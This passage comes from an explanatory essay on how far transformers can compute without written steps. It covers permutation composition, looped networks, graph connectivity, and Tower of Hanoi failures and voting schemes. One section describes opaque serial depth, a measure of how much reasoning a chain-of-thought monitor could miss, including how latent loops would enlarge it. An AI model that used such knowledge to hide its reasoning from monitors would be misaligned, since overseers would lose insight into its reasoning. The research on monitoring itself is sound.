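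Ten rounds of extra layers are enough to combine 1,024 shuffles, but ten written tokens probably are not. Combining the shuffles in pairs leaves 512 results to pass on after the first round. Extra layers can pass on all of these because they receive the stored values from every position, whereas a token passes on only one symbol. Layers are a more efficient way to add depth on this task, although a model can write more tokens without any change to its design.

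Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose shuffles of five objects, with and without written intermediate steps. Each answer was a single number from 1 to 5, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Models without written steps mostly scored about that, while models that wrote out the steps solved the task well. In a third condition, models received all the intermediate results as training targets but could not write them down before answering. These models also failed, so the written steps did more than provide extra training information.

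### Erasing the chain of thought

He and colleagues asked what a trained model can still do if someone replaces its chain of thought before it answers. They defined the ceiling of a task as the highest accuracy that any circuit of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach. If the replacement text does not depend on what the model wrote, producing the text and then the answer takes only a fixed number of forward passes. The model's accuracy therefore cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

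On long sequences of the 60 even shuffles, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can barely beat random guessing (1/60, or 1.67%) unless it writes down intermediate results. This assumes a version of the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Four-layer transformers that wrote down every intermediate result were 100% accurate on sequences of up to 128 shuffles. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy dropped to between 1.48% and 1.88%.

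Transformers that did not write out intermediate results could still compose short sequences of permutations. They handled about 8 permutations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. The last figure may be too low, since the longest inputs had only 128 permutations.

They also found that models that wrote only every kth intermediate result did no better than guessing, and only those that wrote all of them succeeded. For small k, a four-layer model should have had enough depth, because other four-layer models could follow about 30 shuffles in one forward pass. But those models had been given the correct result after every shuffle during training, so the lack of these extra targets seems a likelier reason than depth.

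He and colleagues also described the shuffles in words to Qwen3 models, as rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight when it could finish its chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, no model exceeded 3% for any number of rotations. This is weak evidence for the depth limit. Four rotations need only two rounds of pairing, and the models did equally badly on two other 60-state tasks that are in TC⁰, including addition modulo 60.

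### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and physical simulation, more parallel computation is not enough and progress requires more sequential steps. One example is Rule 110, which updates each cell in a row based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's state many updates later is as hard to parallelise as any problem solvable in polynomial time.

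They use "inherently serial" more strictly than Li and colleagues. They call a task serial only if the depth it requires grows faster than every power of log n. Composing shuffles of five objects takes depth log n, so they would call it parallel, while Li and colleagues call it inherently serial. The claim that any task is serial in the stricter sense also rests on an unproved conjecture.

Liu and colleagues' example of a hard Sudoku puzzle is a useful illustration, but it does not fit the definition, because the theory concerns growing inputs and a 9 × 9 grid has a fixed size. They acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and that a parallel method may solve most practical instances or approximate the answer well enough.

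They also suggest that a lack of serial computation helps explain why machine-learning systems often generalise poorly outside their training data. This can be only part of the explanation, because addition, multiplication and parity are all in TC⁰, and trained networks still often fail at them on longer inputs.

### Measuring the depth of real models

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to quantify the depth of actual models. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest calculation a model can do without producing an intermediate result that people can read. In an ordinary language model, that calculation happens between one token and the next. The measure is meant to estimate how much reasoning someone monitoring the chain of thought could miss.

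Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, as does applying a simple function to one number. Adding 2,048 numbers counts as 11 steps, because pairs can be added in parallel. The exact definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large model, so the published figures are upper bounds.

For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the input adds only 20 steps.

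Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculated a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 11 billion of its parameters for each token. The same automatic method gave 11,268 for the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts design probably reduces depth, but the comparison is uneven because the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and the Gemma model has 48.

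Most of the 11,662 steps in this bound are parts of large sums, and composing two shuffles may take several layers, so the bound doesn't necessarily mean that the model can make 11,662 deductions before it writes a token. Opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing designs. If a model fed its internal vectors back into itself for 1,000 steps instead of writing tokens, and nobody could interpret the vectors, its opaque serial depth would be about 1,000 times as large.

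### Particular models at particular lengths

The limits from circuit theory apply when n is large enough, and they do not give the length at which a particular model must fail. At short lengths, a large model could in principle succeed by memorising, since there are only about 13 million sequences of four even shuffles. Eight shuffles give about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ sequences, too many to memorise realistically, but three rounds of pairing are enough to compose them. A model may also find a shortcut that works on most of the inputs it receives.

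As with parity, training can miss a solution that the network could represent. He and colleagues tested a third task with 60 states, which combines the even shuffles of four objects with addition modulo 5. It is in TC⁰, so its ceiling is 100%. Without written steps, their small transformers reached only 25% on 128 inputs. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counts and got the rest right only by chance.

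For most practical problems, nobody knows the limit of what a fixed number of layers can compute. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. He et al. interpret the remaining accuracy as the share of problems the models can solve without serial reasoning. The true share may be higher, since these models learned to answer after writing out their reasoning and may be worse at answering immediately than they could be.

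More recent models can do a fair amount without written steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 was right about half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes. This time has doubled about once a year since 2019. A person may need three minutes to recall facts or to do many small calculations that a network can do in parallel, so the time does not directly measure depth.

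Some models also benefit from extra tokens that contain no reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, adding filler such as a list of numbers to the prompt raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Filler gives a model more positions to calculate with but no more layers, so the gain presumably came from work it could do in parallel.

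## Graph connectivity: running the same layers more times

A looped network, also called a recurrent-depth network, applies the same layers repeatedly, so users can run more loops after training without adding parameters. Researchers hope that a network trained on small problems with a few loops will solve larger ones with more loops. This is possible in principle, since a transformer can compose n shuffles by repeating one block about log₂ n times.

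Many looped transformers also add the original input again at every loop. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) writes this as H(t) = Block(H(t−1) + H(0)), where H(t) is the network's internal state after t loops, H(0) is the encoded input, and Block is the shared set of layers. In that design, the training loss applies only to the answer after the last loop.

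### Mazes and overthinking

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained looped image networks to mark the shortest route through 9 × 9 mazes. The networks solved about half of a set of 13 × 13 mazes with the 20 loops used in training, and over 70% with 25 loops. The researchers also trained looped networks on the version of the parity task that has an answer at every position, using 32-bit rows and 9 to 11 loops. These networks got 25% to 35% of 40-bit rows right with the same number of loops, and over 90% with more loops.

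Running such networks for much longer made their answers worse again. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* and made two changes to prevent it. They gave the network the original problem again at every loop, and they started part of the training from a half-finished state reached after a random number of loops, so that the network could not rely on counting loops.

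Networks trained this way on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes and 74% of 201 × 201 mazes. Most failures on the largest mazes had a single wrong pixel. Parity accuracy on 512-bit rows rose from 0% to 97%. The networks had learned to approach a fixed point, a state that further loops leave almost unchanged. When Bansal and colleagues erased the state of a network that had already solved a maze, it solved the maze again from the input.

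### A formula for a looped transformer

These experiments do not explain how far a given network will extrapolate. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain this for a very simple transformer in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*. Its task is to determine whether a route connects each pair of nodes in a graph.

In their main example, they trained the transformer with three loops on a graph made of eight separate paths of four nodes each, then tested it on two separate paths of 16 nodes each. With six loops, it was right about every pair of nodes. Both graphs have 32 nodes, so the test goes beyond the training range in path length but not in number of nodes.

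The input is a matrix P that describes a random walk on the graph. On a path, a walker at an inner node stays there with probability ½ and moves to each neighbour with probability ¼. A walker at an end stays with probability ¾. Entry (i, j) of P^m is the probability that a walker starting at node i is at node j after m steps. After enough steps, the walker is about equally likely to be at any node on its own path and is never on the other path, so P^m shows which nodes are connected.

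After t loops, the transformer's state is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E).

- P^(3^t) is the random walk after 3^t steps. Each loop multiplies three copies of the current matrix together, so the number of steps triples from 3 to 9 to 27.
- E is a matrix in which every entry is 1/N, where N is the number of nodes. It treats all pairs of nodes alike and contains no information about the graph.
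- γ is a single number that summarises the trained weights. If γ is 1, the two E terms cancel and the state is exactly P^(3^t). If γ is below 1, every loop moves the state closer to E.
- The exponent (3^t − 1)/2 is 1, 4, 13 and 40 after the first four loops. It grows so fast because each loop cubes the fading from earlier loops as well as the walk, and then adds one more factor of γ.

With γ = 0.999, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.987 after three loops, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight. So a flaw that is barely noticeable at the training depth can erase almost all the information about the graph within a few more loops.

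### The extrapolation window

To decide whether nodes i and j are connected, the transformer divides their entry in H_t by the geometric mean of the diagonal entries for i and j. It answers yes if this score is above ½. In the example with 16-node paths, γ is about 0.99998, and the formula gives these scores:

| Loops | Steps of the walk | Two ends of the same path | Nodes on different paths |
|---|---|---|---|
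| 3 | 27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 729 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 177,147 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The transformer is therefore correct with any number of loops from 5 to 10. Yang and colleagues write that it succeeds with 6 and fails with fewer or more, which understates this range.

The lower limit of the window depends on the test graph. The two ends of a path are only 15 edges apart, but a random walk rarely gets from one to the other in the 81 steps it has taken after four loops. Longer paths need more loops. The upper limit depends mainly on γ, and therefore on training. With too many loops, E dominates the state and the transformer predicts connections between separate paths. If every node in the test graph is connected to every other, the window has no upper limit because no predicted connection can be false.

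### How training sets the limit

Training pushes γ below 1 because the walk has not quite finished spreading at the training depth. After 27 steps on a four-node path, the walker is still slightly more likely to be near its starting point. Mixing in a little of E makes the squared error slightly smaller. With K training loops, Yang and colleagues prove that training converges to

γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1)),

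where δ is the average squared error that remains after 3^K steps of the walk, and κ is the average number of separate components in the training graphs, minus one. In the example, δ/κ is about 0.0002.

If both of the transformer's weight matrices are the identity matrix, γ is exactly 1, and the transformer would be right with any large enough number of loops. Yang and colleagues started several of their experiments from these weights, so in those cases training introduced the flaw that limits extrapolation. The weights with the lowest training loss did not extrapolate best. Most of the algorithm was built into the design, as in the shortest-path networks with a built-in minimum.

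Training with more loops leaves a smaller error and brings γ closer to 1. In graphs with 8,192 nodes, transformers trained on 13-node paths solved paths of up to 18 nodes after training with three loops, 56 with four and 1,000 with five. With six, they solved every length up to 4,096, the longest tested. For long paths, the theory guarantees success up to almost the square of the training length if the number of training loops just matches what the training paths need. One extra training loop raises this limit to almost the fourth power.

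Harder training examples do not help if the number of loops stays the same. With five training loops, the longest solvable path fell from 1,000 nodes to 32 as the training paths grew from 13 nodes to 93. The transformer trained on 93-node paths could not even solve paths of that length. Five loops are too few for the walk to spread over 93 nodes, so training relied much more on E. The solvable lengths are best cases, because the researchers chose the number of test loops after seeing the test results.

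Training with more loops can also be difficult. When γ started at about 0.96, gradient descent made almost no progress with six or eight loops. With six loops, the factor in the formula starts near 0.96³⁶⁴, which is less than a millionth, and the training signal shrinks with it.

The proof depends on strong simplifications. The attention is linear, with no softmax (the step that normally turns attention scores into positive weights), and there are no feedforward layers. Training uses the exact average loss over all possible relabellings of the nodes, and the starting weights treat all nodes alike. Without this symmetry, a single number γ would not describe the trained weights. Ordinary looped transformers also often have a limited range of useful loop counts, but they may fail for other reasons.

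### Chains of facts

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. For example, answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. They trained small transformers on 40,000 made-up facts and many two-hop questions, but left 5% of the facts out of all the training questions. They then tested whether the models could combine two of these unused facts.

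Ordinary transformers with four or eight layers failed this test however long they trained. A four-layer block that ran twice or more succeeded, but only after a delay like the one in modular addition. The networks first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new questions that recombined facts from the training questions, and much later could combine the unused facts. This took about 7,000 passes through the data when the block ran twice and 2,000 when it ran four times.

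The reason seems to be where the networks store facts. In the eight-layer transformer, the first hop on unused facts gave a result only in the last layers, so no layers were left to look up the second fact. A looped network can look up both facts in the same layers, in successive loops.

A second experiment tested longer chains. Each of 10 relations was a permutation of 200 entities, so a question with k hops is a version of the shuffle task, in which the network has to find where one object ends up after k shuffles. Training started with short chains and added longer ones whenever accuracy reached 95%. With the same number of loops as in training, every network struggled on longer chains than it had trained on. With more loops, several of them went further:

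| Loops in training | Longest training chain | Longest chain reached |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops |
| Random, 2 to 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops |
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |

Networks trained with four loops or fewer did not benefit from extra loops. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers did not generalize beyond their training range at all.

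The gains stopped because of overthinking. As the number of loops increased, the correct answer's score first pulled ahead of the others and then steadily lost its lead. The lead peaked at a lower value on longer chains, which left less room for error. The network trained with a random number of loops stopped improving on unseen lengths after about 15 loops. Kohli and colleagues also tried adding the input back at every loop, as in the maze networks, but this did not solve the problem.

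Networks did much better in an earlier version of the experiment, where those trained on chains of up to 40 hops still did well at 80. But when the researchers replaced parts of the network's internal state with values from another question, only changes near the end of the chain had much effect. The last few relations in that data set were often enough to guess the answer, presumably because many different routes led to the same entities. Permutations remove this shortcut because different starting points always lead to different end points.

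### A 280-parameter circuit evaluator

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built a looped transformer with 280 trainable parameters that evaluates logical expressions exactly. Given ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), it works through the following steps:

1. It counts brackets from both ends, adding 1 for an opening bracket and subtracting 1 for a closing one, to find the most deeply nested parts. Here these are (1 OR 0) and (NOT 0).
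2. Attention collects the symbols within each of these parts separately, and a small feedforward network replaces each part with its value. This leaves (1 AND 1).
3. The next loop replaces (1 AND 1) with 1. No brackets remain, so the transformer stops.

The number of loops therefore equals the nesting depth, which is 2 in this example. Ito and colleagues proved that, with weights chosen by hand, the transformer evaluates every properly bracketed expression correctly. They also trained it from random weights on expressions of depth 1 and 2. Nine of ten runs succeeded, and the trained networks correctly evaluated all 100 test expressions at each depth from 3 to 30. The longest expression had 7,441 tokens. Larger versions, with 924 and 4,416 parameters, did equally well on arithmetic modulo 10 and on nested lists of operations such as maximum and minimum.

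There are only ten logical expressions of depth 1: four with AND, four with OR and two with NOT. A deeper expression contains more of these parts but no new kinds, so the feedforward network never has to extrapolate. The cellular automaton for multiplication had the same advantage.

The design cannot do everything that a larger transformer can. Its input must be fully bracketed, so the network never has to work out the structure of an expression. Each operation can take at most three inputs, and according to Ito and colleagues, the design does not directly support long addition with carries.

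### Looped language models

Gains on unseen depths have been smaller in language models. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters to choose between given answers without writing any text. They trained it with eight loops on two tasks with up to eight steps and tested it on up to 16 steps.

In the first task, each person says that the previous one lies or tells the truth, and the model has to decide whether the last person is honest. This is a parity problem stated in words, because the answer depends on whether the number of accusations is odd or even. The second task is a version of the shuffle task, in which five people swap objects in pairs and the model has to say who ends up with a particular object.

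The model could follow more steps when it ran more loops. On the honesty task, it stayed above 75% accuracy for up to 3 steps with one loop, 6 with two and 11 with four. With eight loops, it averaged 72.6% on 9 to 16 steps, where guessing would give 50%. On the swapping task, it averaged 63.7%, where guessing would give 20%. A model without loops but with three times as many parameters scored 50.0% on the longer honesty chains.

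Running more than the eight loops used in training did not help on either task. On Gan and colleagues' broader test of about 10,000 questions, accuracy fell from 72.0% with eight loops to 70.1% with 16. *ARLoop* (2026) similarly reports that language models trained with up to four loops did not predict text any better with more, even after the researchers trained the extra parameters that the additional loops needed.

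### What separates exact from limited extrapolation

Ito and colleagues' comparison with standard looped transformers shows how much the built-in structure matters. The standard transformers trained on the same expressions, ran for the same number of loops, and were given the number of loops to run at test time. On logical expressions, their accuracy was 98% to 100% at depth 2 but only 50% to 61% at depth 3, where guessing would give 50%.

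Training on single steps was therefore not enough, since an expression of depth 1 is one step of the algorithm. It was also not always necessary, since Bansal and colleagues trained their maze networks with only finished solutions as targets, and the networks still solved mazes far larger than those in training. Gan and colleagues applied the loss after every loop, but the target was always the final answer, so their model was not trained on the intermediate steps.

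How the network treats small errors between loops seems to matter more. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) tested this in *LSTM-UT* with Rule 30, a cellular automaton like Rule 110 in which one wrong cell can soon spoil much of the row. Each loop had to update a row of 64 cells once. They trained transformers on 1 to 12 updates and checked only the final row.

A plain looped transformer computes x + Δ(x) at each loop, where x is its current state and Δ(x) is the change that the layers make. In all five training runs of this design, the share of rows that were completely right fell below 95% between 18 and 31 updates. Kavuncu and Hafez then changed only the formula, to 0.9x + Δ(x). The new version got 99.6% of rows completely right after 60 updates. A small error in its state halved within about 6 loops, compared with 39 in the plain version.

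Fading helps the Rule 30 network, though it ruined the connectivity transformer's answer, because the Rule 30 layers write a new row at every loop. The factor of 0.9 therefore mainly removes what is left of old states, including old errors. In the connectivity transformer, nothing restores the information about the graph once it has faded. Fading also doesn't work reliably in every design. When Kavuncu and Hafez added the same factor to a version with learned gates, which control how much of each change to keep, only two of five runs stayed accurate for 60 updates.

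Ito and colleagues' transformer goes further by converting each result into an exact symbol before the next loop. This removes small errors, as rounding between steps did in multiplication.

Fixed points help only when the correct answer stops changing. They suit mazes and connectivity, where a finished solution should stay the same however long the network runs, but not Rule 30, where the row has to change at every step. Chains of facts are harder to classify because the answer should stay the same after the last hop, but an entity's name doesn't show whether any relations are left to follow. In a maze, the network can check a marked route against the picture at any time. This difference may explain why adding the input back at every loop prevented overthinking in mazes but not in chains of facts.

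## The Tower of Hanoi: long procedures carried out in writing or in code

A looped network keeps its intermediate results in its internal state, but a language model can write each result down and read it back, for as many steps as its output limit allows. Every written token is an exact symbol, so a small internal error disappears as long as the model still picks the right token. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) describes this as a form of error correction. But a wrong token stays in the text, and later steps build on it.

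The Tower of Hanoi is a good test of how long a network can keep following a procedure. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves M(n) is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, 10 disks take 1,023 and 20 disks take 1,048,575.

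Each move is easy for anyone who knows the procedure. If the player writes the move number in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the player moves the third-smallest disk.

### Collapse at seven or eight disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and a simulator checked the list of moves in the final answer. An attempt succeeded only if every move was legal and the whole stack ended on the third peg.

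Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18% of puzzles with eight disks and almost none with nine. Near that point, the models started to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits.

In another test, the prompt contained pseudocode for the recursive procedure, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues found the same thing with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. That result is weaker evidence, because the pseudocode for Checker Jumping is a trial-and-error search, and a model that follows it still has to work through dead ends. The pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi contains no search, so the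 models evidently had trouble carrying out the procedure, whether or not they could have found it themselves.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Alex Lawsen replied within weeks in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of his objections is that the test does not separate reasoning from the ability to produce very long answers. If a move takes about ten tokens, the answer takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, while Claude and DeepSeek had a limit of 64,000. The prompt also required complete lists of moves in the models' reasoning, so even 12 disks might not have fit within the limit.

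Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the results for more than 12 disks. They also point out that the first wrong move usually came early. With eight disks, it came around move 40 or 50 of 255, when the model had used only a small part of its limit. That is a convincing answer for the puzzle sizes at which the collapse began.

Another objection concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. Some of the original puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three people can't get six or more pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues now use only smaller puzzles. The change doesn't affect their conclusion much, since most models failed with three pairs, and it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi results.

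Lawsen also let the same models answer with a short program that prints every move. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Thinking AI isn't so smart after all, Apple study finds*, Claude, Gemini and o3 easily solved puzzles with 15 disks this way. The article also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus as saying that most people cannot solve the puzzle with eight disks.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for such a famous puzzle are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about a model's reasoning. They have a point, but the programs still show that the models had the general procedure available. Failing to write out 255 moves is therefore good evidence that a model cannot reliably carry out the solution in text, but poor evidence that it does not know how to solve the puzzle.

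Somewhat newer models also fail on large enough puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but at the fourth level every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed. The paper defines a collapse as failing to produce a complete, readable answer within the model's budget, which is different from making a wrong move. GPT-5 Pro was one of the models that collapsed, although it had the best results across all nine puzzles. The paper did not test the stronger models released later in 2026.

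### Small error rates over many moves

If errors are independent, as in the simple formula for failed carries, and the model never corrects one, it gets M moves right with probability p^M, where p is its accuracy per move:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.9999% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | above 99.9% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | above 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 99.9% |
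| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 97% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 35% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves the ten-disk puzzle in 36% of attempts. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the error rate has to halve to keep the same odds. With 20 disks, the model can make only about one error per million moves. We should therefore expect a sudden collapse even if the model works the same way at every size.

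Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps a model can complete with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) when its accuracy per step is p. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that looks tiny on a short test can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

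However, the error rate per move seems to rise as the tower gets taller, even near the start of the solution. With eight disks, a first mistake around move 40 or 50 suggests an error rate of at least 2% per move. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved only about half of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

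Sinha and colleagues studied how errors build up in an even simpler task. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested did the first step almost perfectly. But without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

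To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones. Even when all of these were correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the less accurate the models became. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training to predict likely text, since a text that already contains mistakes is likely to contain more. The effect also appeared in larger models.

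Reasoning models did not, and they could complete many more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432. If half of GPT-5's attempts succeed at that length, its error rate is about one in 3,000 steps. At that rate, it would solve an 11-disk puzzle, which takes 2,047 moves, about half the time if moving a disk were as easy for the model as adding a number.

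Raju and Netrapalli propose a different formula for the collapse. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless, and included the binary rule in the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased.

In their account, attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and these small errors add up over the text until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise level r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With q = 2 it becomes

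accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If accuracy is 50% at 100 moves, the new formula predicts 94% at 50 moves and 16% at 200, while the formula for independent errors predicts 71% and 25%. The new formula therefore predicts a longer stretch of near-perfect answers and then a steeper fall. It fitted most of the data on eight tasks well, while the formula for independent errors did not.

Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that the models accumulate small errors and that their reasoning does not collapse. The models failed even when they were given the rule, which supports this interpretation. The fit alone is weaker evidence about the cause, because a version of the formula with uncorrelated errors fits about as well when q takes other values.

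### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks by asking language models for one move at a time. An ordinary program runs the whole process:

1. It sends the current position to a model, which returns one move and the new position.
2. It discards answers with warning signs, such as a wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong has often made other mistakes too.
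3. It repeats the question until one answer has k more votes than any other, and accepts that answer.
4. It passes the new position to the next call, without any of the earlier text.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that there is only one competing wrong answer. The vote then picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 99% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the whole solution succeeds about a third of the time. With k = 4, it succeeds 99% of the time and needs only about four model calls per move. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough.

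The result shows that a system can complete a million steps despite an error rate of 1% per step, but it is not evidence that a model can do so by itself. Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step, and their program repeated the step, kept the current position and counted the votes. The model only had to produce one move per call from a position with 20 disks, and earlier moves did not make any call longer or harder. The multiplication network divided the work in the same way, but it rounded its cells after every step instead of using votes.

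Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If p is 40%, the right answer wins 23% of votes with k = 3 and 2% with k = 10, so asking more often makes the result worse. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this problem in Checker Jumping, a puzzle that takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour, or 195 moves for n = 13. When o4-mini made one move per call, voting solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11, 16% with n = 12 and none with n = 13.

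Most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time. The model's usual error was to choose the right move but leave one R out of a long row of identical Rs when writing down the new position. In the Tower of Hanoi, where each disk has its own number, no move had an error rate above 8% with up to 12 disks. A puzzle with under 200 moves can therefore be harder to complete by voting than one with a million.

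Pushkin and Abbé got further by giving the model a little more context. When the votes for a move disagree, their system prompts the model to write eight moves in a row, starting from the current position or the one before it, and compares the predictions. This solved 76% of puzzles with n = 13. The extra context helped because the model often got a hard move right when it started from an earlier position. Each puzzle took about 7 million tokens for 195 moves.

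### Whether written reasoning extrapolates

All these tests use models whose training data are largely secret, so nobody outside the companies can tell which puzzle sizes lie outside the training range. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this problem by training language models from scratch in an artificial environment, then changing the task, length or format of the questions. The researchers conclude that written reasoning follows patterns from the training data and becomes "a brittle mirage" when questions depart from those patterns.

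Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed after about four moves in a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. They suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training.

However, large models may not fail in the same places as small ones. We have little reason to expect a model trained only on a few artificial operations to handle a new one. A model trained on much of the internet has encountered many tasks, lengths and formats, so a change that falls outside the small model's training range may fall within the large one's. Reasoning models also receive further training that rewards correct final answers, which can teach them to check and revise their work. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes misled the other models they tested but not the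 reasoning models. The experiments with small models show that written steps do not guarantee extrapolation, but we can't use them to predict how far a particular large model will get.

Kraus and colleagues proved that written steps with a fixed vocabulary generalise reliably to greater lengths only on problems in TC⁰. On problems outside TC⁰, their idealised learner fails at some longer length, however long the training examples become. But this limit cannot explain the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, because each move can be worked out directly from its number. The position of the lowest 1 in the move number, written in binary, identifies the disk. The remainder when the number of times that disk has already moved is divided by 3 identifies its peg.

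Kraus and colleagues also identify two operations that do not extend well to longer texts: copying an arbitrary string, and finding the latest of several mentions of the same thing. To locate disk 3, a model may have to find its latest move among hundreds. Their format with labels and recorded changes, described earlier, avoids both problems. Suppose disk 3 starts on peg A and the text records A to C, C to B and B to A. Peg A has one start, one arrival and one departure, so the disk is there. Each of the other pegs has one arrival and one departure. The model can find the disk by counting, without knowing which move came last.

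The usual notation for the Tower of Hanoi already works this way, since every move names the disk, the old peg and the new peg. The collapse still occurs, so a good notation is not enough in practice. But the notation may partly explain why models get much further in this puzzle than in Checker Jumping, where the checkers have no labels. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers for a similar reason but have not tested it. Kraus and colleagues did find that using their formats in prompts improved the answers of existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

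### Letting a program make the moves

A complete program for the Tower of Hanoi is very short:

```
def solve(n, source, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, source, target, spare)
        print(n, source, target)
        solve(n - 1, spare, source, target)
```

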